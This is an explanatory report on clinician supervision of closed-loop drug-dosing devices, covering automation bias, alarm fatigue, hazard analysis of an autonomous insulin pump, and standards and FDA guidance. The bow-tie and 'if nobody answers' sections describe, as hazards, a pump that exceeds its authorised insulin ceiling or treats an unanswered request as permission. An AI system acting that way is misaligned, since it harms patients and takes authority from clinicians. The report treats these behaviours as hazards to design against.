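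*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 US hospital clinicians on written cases of severe breathing difficulty. The clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when shown wrong AI predictions.

The same researchers then hid the wrong predictions and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians left more conditions untreated than when they had no AI. They may have taken the message as a hint that nothing was wrong, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. This suggests that a person who takes over from a closed-loop device after a fault may not decide as well as someone who has been treating the patient by hand throughout.

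Training offers only partial protection against AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors who received correct advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received advice with planted errors in half of their cases scored 73.3%.

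Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a remedy in a later trial with 72 doctors (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026). They told one group how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmarks and put a traffic light beside each recommendation, coloured according to the average score it received from three other language models. These measures raised the doctors' scores by 7.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Part of the gain probably came from the three models, which provided an independent check much as a second blood pressure sensor would.

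*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The effect was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, and strongest among paid online participants with little reason to try hard. This pattern fits the intensive care results but not the mammogram results, since the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task.

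The size of the error may explain the difference. A doctor can recognise an extreme dose of norepinephrine immediately, while a mammogram in the wrong category looks like a matter of judgment. The intensive care doctors had also committed to a dose before they saw the AI's, which gave them something to compare it with. If the size of the error is the reason, human review is weakest against moderate errors, which fixed limits also let through.

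How well people review AI output also depends on how much effort a correction takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when correcting one took extra work. A clinician may be able to accept a dose with one tap, but questioning it properly means checking the sensor, the line and the patient.

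These experiments tested people on a series of separate recommendations, and none had anyone supervise a working controller for hours. That makes the task closer to approving individual actions than to watching a pump that has run without error all night.

### Alarm fatigue

People who watch a device depend on its alarms, but intensive care units already have far too many. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 device alarms per adult patient per day, with more than 80% needing no action. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear an alarm about every 53 seconds.

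Hospital staff learn to ignore many alarms. According to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, several studies found that over 60% of alarms got no timely response. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recorded 80 alarm-related deaths between January 2009 and June 2012, and the true number may be several times higher.

Infusion pumps also alarm often. Waterson and Bedner counted 4.5 alarms per infusion in critical care and 8.6 in children's intensive care. The pumps used the same sounds and lights for every drug, so a blocked antibiotic infusion sounded the same as a blocked vasopressor infusion. When infusions of norepinephrine and similar drugs stopped, staff usually responded within one half-life of the drug, but many responses were much slower. The paper also cites an earlier study in which about 3% of pump alarms went unresolved for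 more than four minutes.

Those few slow responses matter more than the average. In the earlier example of a stopped norepinephrine pump, staff had about 4 minutes 40 seconds to notice and act before the patient suffered lasting harm. A hospital could report an average response of one minute and still have some responses of five minutes, which would be too late.

A closed-loop device would add alarms for lost signals and for doses at their limit, but it might prevent some existing alarms by keeping blood pressure steadier. The net effect will depend on the device, and researchers could measure it by counting every alarm in the room during a trial.

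Too many alarms can make nurses distrustful as well as inattentive. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* reports a survey of 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital, in which 26.8% tended to trust AI alerts too much and 32.2% tended to resist them. Alert fatigue was the factor most closely linked to an intention to override. The survey measured only intentions, and the nurses might behave differently on a ward. But the results suggest that a hospital can't fix supervision just by telling everyone to be more sceptical.

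### Should a clinician approve every consequential action?

The World Health Organization's principle on human autonomy is that "the final decision should remain with humans", as *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) quotes it. Physician associations opposed removing human oversight in Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, according to Scientific American. The American Medical Association has made a more flexible demand for "risk-based oversight" of generative AI.

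Many nurses want to keep the final say because they can notice things the software cannot detect. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, intensive care nurses told interviewers that they would check the monitor and the patient before acting on an AI recommendation. One pointed out that the monitor readings the AI relies on may be wrong. A misplaced pressure sensor, for example, produces false readings. Adam Hart's refusal to give fluids to a patient with failing kidneys is another example of why nurses want the final say.

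This argument for approval is convincing when there is one decision and time to make it, but less so for titration, where doctors do not approve every dose even now. Festor and colleagues note that doctors usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output and let the nurse adjust the drug within a reasonable range. A doctor who sets a controller's target could be said to make the final decision in the same sense. The important difference is that a nurse who adjusts the drug by hand is at the bedside and may notice that the patient looks worse.

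Some hospital leaders expect routine dose adjustments to stop needing human approval. In February 2026, MedCity News' *NYU Langone Health* reported the views of Devin Mann and Paul Testa, who lead digital health and health informatics at the New York hospital system. Their AI assistant helps adjust medication for patients who measure their blood pressure at home. A person still approves the changes, but Mann expects this to be unnecessary in five years. Testa argues that the adjustments follow clear guidelines and objective data, and that patients now take six to nine months to reach their target because each change requires another contact with the health system.

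Their argument is about medication for people at home and doesn't carry over directly to norepinephrine. A clinician could approve a home patient's new dose within a day and barely slow the treatment, so the main reason to remove approval is the shortage of staff, rather than speed as with norepinephrine. The home patient also has much longer to report a problem, although the clinic may not hear about it if nobody is looking at the readings.

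A system's own warnings matter more when a human no longer has to approve its actions. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, compare the human on the loop to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student comes to the office. This works if the software detects cases it cannot handle, and they argue that current AI is poor at this. Simple controllers have the same weakness when a false reading looks plausible.

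A third group doubts that human review offers much protection and suspects that it mainly gives the hospital somebody to blame. If a nurse approves 960 doses in a shift and one injures a patient, the record will show that the nurse approved it, even though nobody could have properly reviewed all 960. Scientific American reports a similar complaint that clinicians have to deal with the consequences of alerts nobody can explain.

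How often blame falls this way is unknown. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found no study that compared ways of assigning accountability or examined what happened after an AI-related error. However the hospital assigns responsibility, an approval step should count as a safeguard only if the reviewer has enough time, information and authority to change the outcome.

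In *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose that the system automatically lose some of its permissions when certain conditions arise, and that a clinician decide whether to restore them. They consider it impractical to review every small action, but argue that one approval at the start isn't enough because the patient's condition changes. The system has to lose these permissions early enough for the clinician to understand the situation and act.

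For the patient on norepinephrine, the triggers might be a dose that has doubled in an hour, conflicting readings from the catheter and the arm cuff, or the need for a second drug. Because stopping the infusion would be dangerous, the controller could keep it running at a safe rate while waiting for approval. This would cut 960 approvals to perhaps a handful per shift and focus them on moderate errors that build up gradually. The proposal is still theoretical, and Liu and Liu warn that clinicians might come to approve these requests out of habit too. It would also miss any fault that doesn't set off a trigger.

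### Measuring whether review works

Felippe and colleagues write that closed-loop studies often describe supervision but rarely measure it. They ask researchers to report how often staff override the device, why they take over and how quickly they respond to alarms.

The most direct measure is the share of planted errors that supervisors catch. A hospital can plant them in a simulator, or in a replay of old records on a screen not connected to a pump. The errors should include moderate ones and false readings as well as tenfold overdoses. The hospital also has to count how often supervisors stop a correct dose, because a supervisor who stopped every dose would catch every error.

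Catching a few planted errors is weak evidence that supervisors rarely miss them. If supervisors catch all 20 errors in a test, their true miss rate could still be about 14%. They would have to catch 59 in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5%.

Researchers can test for automation bias by asking supervisors for their own decision, then showing them a wrong recommendation and measuring how often they abandon a correct judgment for an incorrect one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this measure.

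Takeover time should run from when the device stops until a clinician understands the patient's condition and accepts responsibility. Silencing the alarm doesn't count. Liu and Liu suggest interrupting the system at random in tests and comparing clinicians who have been following the patient with those who have not. The hospital can then compare the slowest takeovers with the time left to intervene. If one takeover in 50 is too slow, a 20-bed unit with one takeover per bed per day will average one dangerous delay every two or three days.

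**The number of patients per supervisor** affects all of these results. If a fifth of each patient's 820 daily alarms need action, that is about seven an hour per patient. Suppose each takes a minute to handle. When one patient's norepinephrine fails, a nurse with two patients has about an 11% chance of being busy with the other patient's alarm. With four patients, the chance is about 34%. Better displays can help somewhat. In *Avatar-based versus conventional vital sign display in a central monitor*, anaesthesia staff who looked at several patients' data for ten seconds remembered about four more vital signs when the screen showed animated figures instead of numbers and waveforms.

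These estimates assume that problems arise independently. A network failure or a faulty update could stop every controller on the unit at once, and a nurse who can rescue one patient in three minutes could not rescue four in that time. Hospitals should also test for simultaneous failures, using the number of staff actually present at night.

The override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. A very low rate may mean that the device works well or that staff have stopped paying attention. Comparing the rate with the results for planted errors helps distinguish the two. It is also worth checking that staff can stop the system at all. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, says that supervisors must have the authority and the technical means to deactivate the system.

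## Hazard analysis of an autonomous insulin pump

Hazard analysis can start while a device is still an idea, whereas testing supervisors with planted errors requires a device or at least a simulator. The Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM) project did such an early analysis with clinicians from an intensive care unit in Derby, England, and issued its final report in February 2022. Its autonomous insulin pump was a scenario written for discussion, and the hospital had no such pump.

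### One patient and three pumps

*Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the project's test case, a 68-year-old with type 2 diabetes who has sepsis after pneumonia and needs intravenous insulin. The researchers imagined three ways of giving the insulin.

| Version | Starting the infusion | Adjusting the infusion |
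|---|---|---|
| Manual | A nurse checks about 70 pieces of information, programs the pump and starts it | The nurse reviews blood sugar results and changes the rate according to a protocol |
| Automated | The pump checks barcodes, programs itself and starts | The system calls the nurse if the records suggest the protocol may not work, for example because the patient takes steroids |
| Autonomous | As above, but the software also picks the protocol | The pump changes the rate using continuous glucose readings, and adapts the protocol to the patient within preset limits |

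Japan's bedside artificial pancreas has controlled insulin automatically for decades. What is new in the autonomous pump is software that rewrites its own dosing protocol. In *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020) put this pump at level 5 on a scale from 0 to 5 that they adapted from one for self-driving cars. Today's smart pumps are at level 2.

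In 2019 the team interviewed 26 people about the scenario: four former intensive care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four regulators. Many expected fewer errors and less work, but one nurse said automatic adjustment would "only free up seconds" because nurses already adjust pumps while assessing the patient. If the pump adjusts itself, staff may look at the patient less often.

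The team also analysed the process with FRAM, SHERPA and NHS Digital's SMART approach, which includes bow-tie analysis. The University of York calls the three methods complementary. The examples below apply each method to the insulin patient.

### FRAM and the verbal order

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) describes how people do a job in practice, including where they depart from the rules. Analysts divide the work into functions, such as ordering a drug or preparing a syringe. For each function they record six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. The output of one function can affect any aspect of another, so analysts can trace how a small variation in one function changes others.

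In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) mapped 38 functions in the Derby unit. They found that doctors sometimes order a drug verbally and write the prescription afterwards, and that a nurse may give a drug first and then find the doctor.

Suppose the nurse can see that the insulin patient will soon need treatment, but nobody has prescribed it. The doctor is busy with another patient and tells the nurse to go ahead, but a pump that requires an electronic order will not start. A short delay would probably not matter much with insulin, but Furniss and colleagues warn that the same rule could be "disastrous in urgent cases". A norepinephrine pump with this rule could leave a patient in shock untreated until a doctor enters the order.

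Sujan and colleagues' design lets the nurse override the rule, and the system then reminds the doctor to complete the order. But an override also lets somebody start an infusion that no doctor has ordered. The unit already has a partial safeguard, since two nurses should hear any verbal order for a high-risk drug. The pump could prompt both nurses to confirm the order.

The map also includes events outside the insulin pump itself. When a patient goes for a CT scan, staff disconnect all but the most critical infusions. If the insulin line is disconnected and the software does not detect this, it will record a rate the patient is not receiving. It may then treat the rise in blood sugar as a sign of insulin resistance and restart insulin at too high a rate. Nurses also sometimes run one drug faster than normal to free a line for another. Some drugs come dissolved in 5% glucose, so 100 millilitres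 contain 5 grams of sugar, and running them faster delivers that sugar sooner.

A list of errors would probably leave out these examples, because nobody in them has made a mistake. In their FRAM analysis, by contrast, Furniss and colleagues deliberately excluded ordinary failures, such as picking up the wrong object, to avoid judging every departure from the rules as bad. They also found little variation in how nurses prepared high-risk drugs, because the unit bought many of them ready-made. That finding would reassure a hospital about syringes, perhaps wrongly.

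The method also takes time. The Derby team met about once a month for nine months to study one process in one unit. *A new approach to identifying safety measures across transfers of care*, which used FRAM to study insulin treatment as patients move between services, likewise found the method valuable but lengthy and specific to its setting.

### SHERPA and the mislabelled syringe

The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) starts from the task as people are supposed to do it. Analysts break the task into small steps and check each one against a list of possible errors, such as skipping the step, doing it too late, doing too much, or doing the right thing to the wrong object. For each credible error, they record the consequence, any later chance to catch the error, and a possible remedy.

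An anaesthetist, an intensive care nurse and a pharmacist helped the SAM team analyse the existing process and then map how it would change with the autonomous pump. The table applies the method to four steps of the insulin task.

| Step | Possible error | With a manual pump | With the autonomous pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the syringe | Nurse takes the wrong drug | Nurse may notice on reading the label | Barcode does not match, so the pump will not start |
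| Check the syringe | Label does not match the contents | Nurse reads the label and proceeds | Barcode matches, so the pump starts |
| Set the rate | Nurse enters 40 instead of 4 | Dose limit may block it | Nurse no longer does this step |
| Answer an alert | Nurse silences it and leaves | Nurse may catch the problem at the next blood sugar test | Pump may carry on without effective supervision |

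Automation makes the first and third errors less likely, but not the second. A barcode identifies the label, and once the barcodes match, the pump in the scenario starts without final human confirmation.

Feedback can then hide the mislabelled syringe, as it can hide defective tubing. Suppose the syringe contains only salt water. The patient's blood sugar rises, so the pump increases the rate from 2 to 4 millilitres an hour, its permitted maximum. A 50-millilitre syringe lasts about 12 hours at that rate. When the nurse loads a correctly labelled replacement, the patient starts to receive twice the insulin they need. If the software has also stored the high requirement in the patient's individual protocol, it could be slow to reduce the dose.

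A nurse adjusting the pump by hand could make the same mistake, but might wonder why a patient who responded yesterday has stopped responding. Engineers could build a similar check into the pump. If blood sugar does not respond to several increases in insulin, the pump should prompt staff to replace the syringe and inspect the line before it changes the protocol. It should also return to a cautious rate after every syringe change.

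An analyst using SHERPA would be less likely to find the CT scan problem, because the scan is outside the insulin task. SHERPA's checklist is also about human errors, so it has no obvious place for a pump that follows its software exactly and still exceeds what the doctor intended.

### Bow-tie analysis and the pump that exceeds its authority

A bow-tie diagram has one hazardous event in the middle. Its possible causes are on the left, each with the barriers that should stop it. Its possible consequences are on the right, with the barriers that should limit the harm. The layout makes it easy to see a cause with no barrier, or a barrier that appears several times.

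One hazard in the SAM scenario is that the pump acts as if it were authorised to exceed clinical guidelines when it is not. A member of the hospital staff described a similar situation in an interview. The protocol allows up to 4 millilitres of insulin an hour, the pump is already at 4, and after 15 minutes the patient's blood sugar is still 25 (about 450 milligrams per decilitre). The interviewee asked, "Does it go up to eight?" and "Does it go up to 12?"

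Fifteen minutes is too short to judge the effect of a rate increase, because an insulin infusion took about 18.5 minutes to have any measurable effect in the volunteer study described earlier. If the pump raised the rate to 6 after 15 minutes, 8 after 30 and 12 after 45, it would reach triple the protocol's maximum before the increase to 8 had a measurable effect.

A fixed maximum may not prevent this. The hospital might set the pump's hard limit at 12 to treat the rare patient who needs that much, while the protocol's limit for this patient is still 4. Software allowed to adapt the protocol could then allow anything up to 12 without any component failing.

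| Part of the bow-tie | Example | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Software treats the protocol's maximum as adjustable | Separate software enforces a ceiling that only a clinician can raise |
| Cause | Glucose sensor reads too high | Second sensor or a blood test |
| Hazardous event | Pump gives more insulin than anyone has authorised | |
| Consequence | Low blood sugar | Low-sugar alarm, and the pump stops |
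| Consequence | Brain injury | Nurse gives glucose in time |

Barriers help most when they fail independently. If the pump's automatic cut-off and its low-sugar alarm each fail once in 100 times, and their failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 times. But a sensor that reads too high can make both fail, because the reading never becomes low enough to trigger either. The chance that both fail could then be close to one in 100, so an engineer who treated them as independent would greatly underestimate the risk.

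A bow-tie diagram's weakness is that an analyst must first think of its central event. The diagram would not reveal that doctors give verbal orders, so an analyst who did not know about them might draw "electronic prescription" as a barrier and assume that it always works. FRAM also shows that nurses in the unit routinely act before they have written permission, and that the unit depends on their judgment about when to do so. A pump that learned from records of their work could learn to act before it has written permission without learning to judge when it should.

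### Handing control to a nurse

At some point the pump has to hand control to a clinician. Sujan and colleagues' 2020 paper divides the design of this handover into when to do it, to whom, what to tell them and how. In the paper's example, the insulin is not working well enough and the pump predicts that it will lose control of the patient's blood sugar. It puts an alert in the electronic record, sounds an alarm and prompts the nurse to take over. The nurse can see the reason for the handover, the pump's past doses and its blood sugar forecast.

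An invented example shows why the forecast matters. Suppose the patient has started steroids, which raise blood sugar. At 3 pm the reading is 220 milligrams per decilitre and rising by 40 an hour, and the pump has just reached its ceiling. If the hospital counts 300 as loss of control, the patient will reach that level at 5 pm at this rate. A nurse needs 10 minutes to check the patient and the line, a doctor needs 20 to decide on a higher ceiling, and the extra insulin takes 30 to have a noticeable effect.

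latest time to alert = predicted loss of control − time to respond − time for treatment to work

This gives 4 pm, when the reading will be 260. If the pump waits until the reading is 300, the patient will reach about 340 before the new dose has much effect.

Alerting at 3 pm would give staff another hour, but the forecast is less reliable then. Insulin's effect builds for hours, so the increases the pump has already made might be enough. *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and timeliness. A silent notice at 3 pm, followed by an audible alarm at 4 pm if the rise continues, would be a reasonable compromise on a unit that already has too many alarms.

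The same paper suggests borrowing a format that clinicians use with each other, called SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). The pump's message might be:

| Part | Message |
|---|---|
| Situation | Blood sugar is 260 and rising by 40 an hour. Insulin is at its ceiling of 4 ml/h. |
| Background | Steroids started at noon. The pump has doubled the rate since then. |
| Assessment | Blood sugar is likely to pass 300 at 5 pm. |
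| Recommendation | Check the syringe and line, then ask a doctor to review the ceiling. |

The recommendation puts the physical check first because the software cannot tell steroid-induced resistance from a loose needle. The software's background information may also be incomplete, for example if somebody gives a drug without recording it.

Choosing who should receive an alert is difficult. The Derby unit usually has one nurse per patient, but colleagues cover during breaks, so an alert addressed to the nurse named in the record could go to someone who is away from the bedside. A text message to a doctor elsewhere in the hospital may help get the ceiling changed, but somebody at the bedside also needs to confirm that they have taken over from the pump. One nurse in the interviews worried about being held responsible for a death and having to tell the coroner that the pump gave no warning.

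For smaller doubts, the 2020 paper proposes an "uncertainty marker". In its example, the software's confidence that the patient needs a different insulin scale is 70%, so it makes the change and displays the marker. If those confidence figures are accurate, three in ten such changes will be wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for a small change in insulin, which leaves time for correction. But the marker is useful only if it appears rarely enough for nurses to investigate it each time.

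Taking over also requires skill. The same paper cites a simulator study of 16 Boeing 747 pilots who were used to automation. Their manual control was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. By analogy, a nurse might remember how to reset a pump but struggle to work out why a patient's blood sugar is rising. The project recommended training to preserve clinical skills, and suggested that hospitals consider new specialist roles for staff who supervise AI.

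### If nobody answers

If nobody answers the pump's request, the safest response depends on whether the patient's blood sugar is rising or falling. If it is rising, the pump can stay at 4 millilitres an hour, repeat the alarm and call the nurse in charge, then a doctor. Another hour of high blood sugar is unlikely to cause most patients lasting harm. The software must not treat an unanswered request as permission to exceed the ceiling, because that would give it more authority when nobody is watching.

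If blood sugar is falling quickly, perhaps because staff have stopped the patient's feed, the pump should stop the insulin without waiting for approval. A short pause in insulin is usually safe, but the insulin already in the patient keeps acting, and this pump cannot give glucose to counter it. The first call should therefore go to several people nearby, because calling them one at a time could use up the time left to intervene.

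### How far the findings go

SAM's results are plausible hazards and design questions from one English intensive care unit. They do not show how often the hazards would occur or whether the proposed remedies would work, because nobody tested a device. The interviews took place in 2019, and all the participants were from the UK. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review that includes the study, counts only four nurses and two pharmacists among the 26 participants.

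The FRAM study is also limited because its authors were its participants, and one nurse provided most of the clinical input. Another unit might handle verbal orders differently, and staff at Derby would probably change their habits once a pump arrived. Still, a hazard analysis can be useful without a representative sample, because one credible account of a verbal order is enough to show that a pump needs a plan for such orders.

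Members of the team have since done broader work. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) reviewed AMLAS, a general method for assuring the safety of machine learning, for use in healthcare. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, argue that safety work on such systems still often focuses on technical measures such as overall performance and neglects the people and organisations around them. In July 2026 York issued version 1.1 of its general *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues. None of these publications tests the insulin pump from the scenario.

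Most evidence from real insulin systems comes from outside intensive care. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, an October 2026 review of randomised trials in type 1 and type 2 diabetes, finds a trend towards more automation but calls the evidence preliminary and human oversight essential. The trials did not focus on intensive care, where infections, steroids and interrupted feeding can all change how much insulin a patient needs.

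Many hospitals also lack the connections assumed in the scenario. The Derby unit was still using paper prescription charts during the FRAM study, so an autonomous pump there would have had no electronic order to read. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 9% to 15% of US hospitals have linked their smart pumps to electronic records. Without such a link, a pump would have no record that the patient had started steroids unless someone entered it.

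## Safety standards for closed-loop devices

After a hazard analysis identifies a device's dangers, the manufacturer has to judge each risk, reduce it and show that the remedy works. For closed-loop devices, the main documents on how to do this are five technical standards and a 2023 FDA guidance document.

### How the standards fit together

The broadest standard is ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices from the first idea to disposal (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2019). Manufacturers must identify hazards, estimate the risks, control them and monitor whether the controls work. They must also set criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the standard does not specify acceptable levels.

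The other four standards are narrower. IEC 60601-1-10, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers closed-loop controllers. The current text, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), applies to many kinds, including fuzzy logic and neural networks. Manufacturers have to specify how the device should respond in normal and worst-case conditions, analyse what could disturb it, and test the whole loop. IEC warns that classical software validation methods may not be enough to keep the risk acceptable in every clinical condition.

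IEC 62304, *Medical device software* (2015), covers how companies develop and maintain medical software. It excludes validation and final release of the device. A company could therefore follow the standard and still produce well-written software that carries out a bad dosing rule.

IEC 60601-1-8, another part of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), ranks alarms by urgency and sets consistent signals for them. ANSI/AAMI/UL 2800-1 covers devices that exchange data and matters when a monitor, a controller and a pump come from different companies. According to UL Standards & Engagement (2022), its publishers split the first edition into four documents in June 2022 without changing the technical content.

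| Standard | Use in a norepinephrine controller | Edition in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Deciding whether the remaining risk of an overdose is acceptable | 2019 |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | Specifying how quickly and closely the controller must reach the target | 2007, amended in 2013 and 2020 |
| IEC 62304 | Managing how programmers write, change and correct the code | 2006, amended in 2015 |
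| IEC 60601-1-8 | Giving a lost pressure signal a suitably urgent alarm | 2006, amended in 2012 and 2020 |
| ANSI/AAMI/UL 2800-1 | Connecting the monitor, controller and pump safely | 2022 |

ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) was reviewed in 2025 and remains current. The three IEC standards are older, and all are being revised or reviewed. A working group has drafted a second edition of the closed-loop standard, but IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* project is still at an early stage. A new edition of the software standard, IEC's *Health software*, is also being prepared. The alarm standard, IEC (2006), has been under periodic review since October 2025.

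The closed-loop standard refers directly to the standards on risk management and alarms. It also referred to IEC 62304 until 2013, when IEC removed the reference because the general standard for medical electrical equipment, IEC 60601-1, already included the necessary software requirements.

### Which requirements are binding

All five standards are voluntary in themselves. IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use. The word "shall" in them marks a requirement for claiming compliance rather than a legal duty.

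A regulator can make a standard binding by writing it into law. The FDA did this with ISO 13485, a quality management standard that has been part of the US regulation for device manufacturers since 2 February 2026. The FDA's closed-loop guidance is not binding. "Should" in the guidance means a recommendation, and manufacturers may take another approach if it satisfies the law. But they still need the FDA's permission to sell the device, so a company that doesn't follow the guidance has to persuade the agency some other way.

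Rule 22 of the European Union's binding medical device regulation puts closed-loop systems in class III, the highest-risk class, when a built-in diagnostic function largely determines the treatment. Johner Institute, a consultancy, thinks it would be absurd to treat every dialysis machine and ventilator this way, though the objection is weaker for a device that controls norepinephrine. The consultancy also reports that the EU has not yet harmonised IEC 60601-1-10 under the regulation. Harmonisation would give manufacturers who follow the standard a legal presumption that they meet the requirements it covers.

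### Patient, device and use hazards

In the September 2023 guidance, the FDA groups hazards by whether they come from the patient, the device or the people using it.

Patients respond differently to the same dose, and one patient's response can change as the illness or other treatments change. The FDA asks manufacturers to compare the device with usual care. A nurse titrating norepinephrine may consider the patient's skin, urine output and alertness, while a controller may use blood pressure alone, so the manufacturer should identify the information the device does not use.

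Device hazards include noisy signals, lost communication, delays and cyberattacks. A monitor or pump that is accurate enough on its own may not be accurate enough in a closed loop. A pump could deliver the right amount over an hour but in uneven bursts. The FDA recommends testing pump accuracy over periods no longer than the interval between the controller's decisions. The controller that Sasaki and colleagues tested in dogs updated every two seconds. At 9 millilitres an hour, a controller with that interval commands 0.005 millilitres per update.

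Manufacturers should also check whether any component they use has been recalled. A company that built a closed loop around the Alaris pump, for instance, would have to consider the tubing sets that perform worst at low flow rates.

Use hazards arise when clinicians go from giving treatment to mostly watching a device give it. Besides automation bias and the loss of awareness described earlier, the FDA lists complacency, or checking the device less often because it seems reliable. Staff may also lose the skill to make decisions that the device now makes. Because such errors are hard to predict, the FDA recommends that clinical studies record how staff respond to faults.

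### Entrance criteria, exit criteria and dose limits

Entrance criteria are the information a device needs before automatic control begins. For norepinephrine, they might include the target pressure, the concentration in the syringe, the current infusion rate and a steady signal from the arterial catheter. The device should not start if any of these is missing.

The FDA defines exit criteria as the information a device gives the user when an automatic mode ends, rather than the conditions for ending it. A nurse taking over needs to know the patient's state, the device's state and how much drug the patient has received. Staff also need this information when the device switches between automatic modes, such as from starting anaesthesia to maintaining it, because they may otherwise respond as if the previous mode were still running.

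The FDA suggests several kinds of limit on the dose:

- a maximum and a minimum rate
- a maximum total over time, counting drug that has yet to act
- a maximum rate of change
- a maximum overshoot or undershoot

A minimum infusion rate is an important safety limit for a vasopressor. In the earlier example of the misplaced transducer, the controller stopped the norepinephrine when a nurse corrected the reading. A minimum rate would have kept some of the drug flowing.

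The limit on how much drug can be waiting to take effect prevents a controller from correcting the same fall in pressure twice. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 55 mmHg and the target is 65. Each extra millilitre an hour raises the pressure steadily over four minutes, by 2.5 mmHg in total. The controller adds 1 millilitre an hour immediately, another after one minute and another after two.

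At three minutes, half of the combined effect has appeared, so the pressure is about 59 mmHg. The three increases will raise it by a further 3.75 mmHg without any new change, so the patient needs only 1 more millilitre an hour. A controller that did not account for this delayed effect would add 2.5 millilitres an hour to close the remaining gap. The pressure would then overshoot the target by almost 4 mmHg, and by more if the controller repeated the mistake.

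FDA also wants the limits to be consistent with the drug's label. If the label sets a maximum rate or total dose, the manufacturer should explain how the controller stays within it.

### Fallback modes and logs

A fallback mode has to suit the drug, the patient and the staff, so the FDA does not prescribe a single mode for all devices. It recommends that the device never interfere with a clinician who needs to take over, and that manufacturers allow for the clinician's reaction time, training and access to the controls.

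The device should log its readings and settings, every change of mode, the number of dose adjustments, and each time a clinician intervenes. Investigators can use this log to find the cause of an accident. Without a record of mode changes, for example, they might be unable to tell whether the controller raised the dose or a nurse did so after the controller had stopped.

A log of commanded doses would not reveal a defective tubing set, so the manufacturer would also need to log an independent measurement of flow.

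### How a normal reading can hide a deteriorating patient

The guidance warns that a closed-loop device can hide a patient's deterioration even when it works as intended. By keeping a vital sign normal, the device can prevent the alarm that would have alerted staff. Staff also no longer have to increase the dose by hand, which would have been another sign that the patient was getting worse.

Suppose the patient recovering from bowel surgery is bleeding internally while a controller adjusts her norepinephrine.

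| Time | Mean arterial pressure | Norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 pm | 65 mmHg | 6 ml/h |
| 2:20 pm | 65 mmHg | 8 ml/h |
| 2:40 pm | 64 mmHg | 10 ml/h |
| 3:00 pm | 65 mmHg | 13 ml/h |

An alarm set for pressures below 60 would stay silent throughout. A nurse titrating by hand would have raised the dose several times and might have asked why the patient kept needing more. The FDA recommends showing current and past doses, with alarms if necessary. In this case, an alarm for a dose that doubles within an hour would sound shortly before 3 pm.

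The FDA does not recommend a particular threshold for such an alarm, so the manufacturer has to choose one and test it in hospital units where staff already hear too many alarms.

### The testing sequence

Manufacturers need both verification, which shows that a device meets its specifications, and validation, which shows that the specified design meets users' needs. A controller that holds blood pressure at 65 mmHg as specified could pass verification but fail validation because nurses cannot tell when it has stopped.

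The FDA recommends choosing tests to suit the device and does not require every stage. A cautious sequence would be:

| Stage | What is artificial | A problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual testing | The patient and the whole device | Oscillation in unusually sensitive patients |
| Hardware-in-the-loop testing | The patient | A pump that starts too slowly |
| Animal study | No part, but the subject is an animal | A bodily response missing from the simulation |
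| Human-factors testing | Usually the patient and the setting | A nurse who misunderstands the fallback mode |
| Clinical study | Nothing | A fault or response that nobody foresaw |

Virtual testing can cover thousands of combinations of patients and faults, including some that would be unethical to create in people. Hardware-in-the-loop testing then connects the real device to a computer model of the patient. Equipment measures what the pump delivers and sends the measurement to the model, which calculates the resulting blood pressure. A signal generator feeds that pressure to the device's sensor.

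The test equipment must not distort the result. An extra delay between the pump and the model could make an otherwise stable controller oscillate. Leaving out the time the drug takes to pass through the tubing would make the controller look safer than it is.

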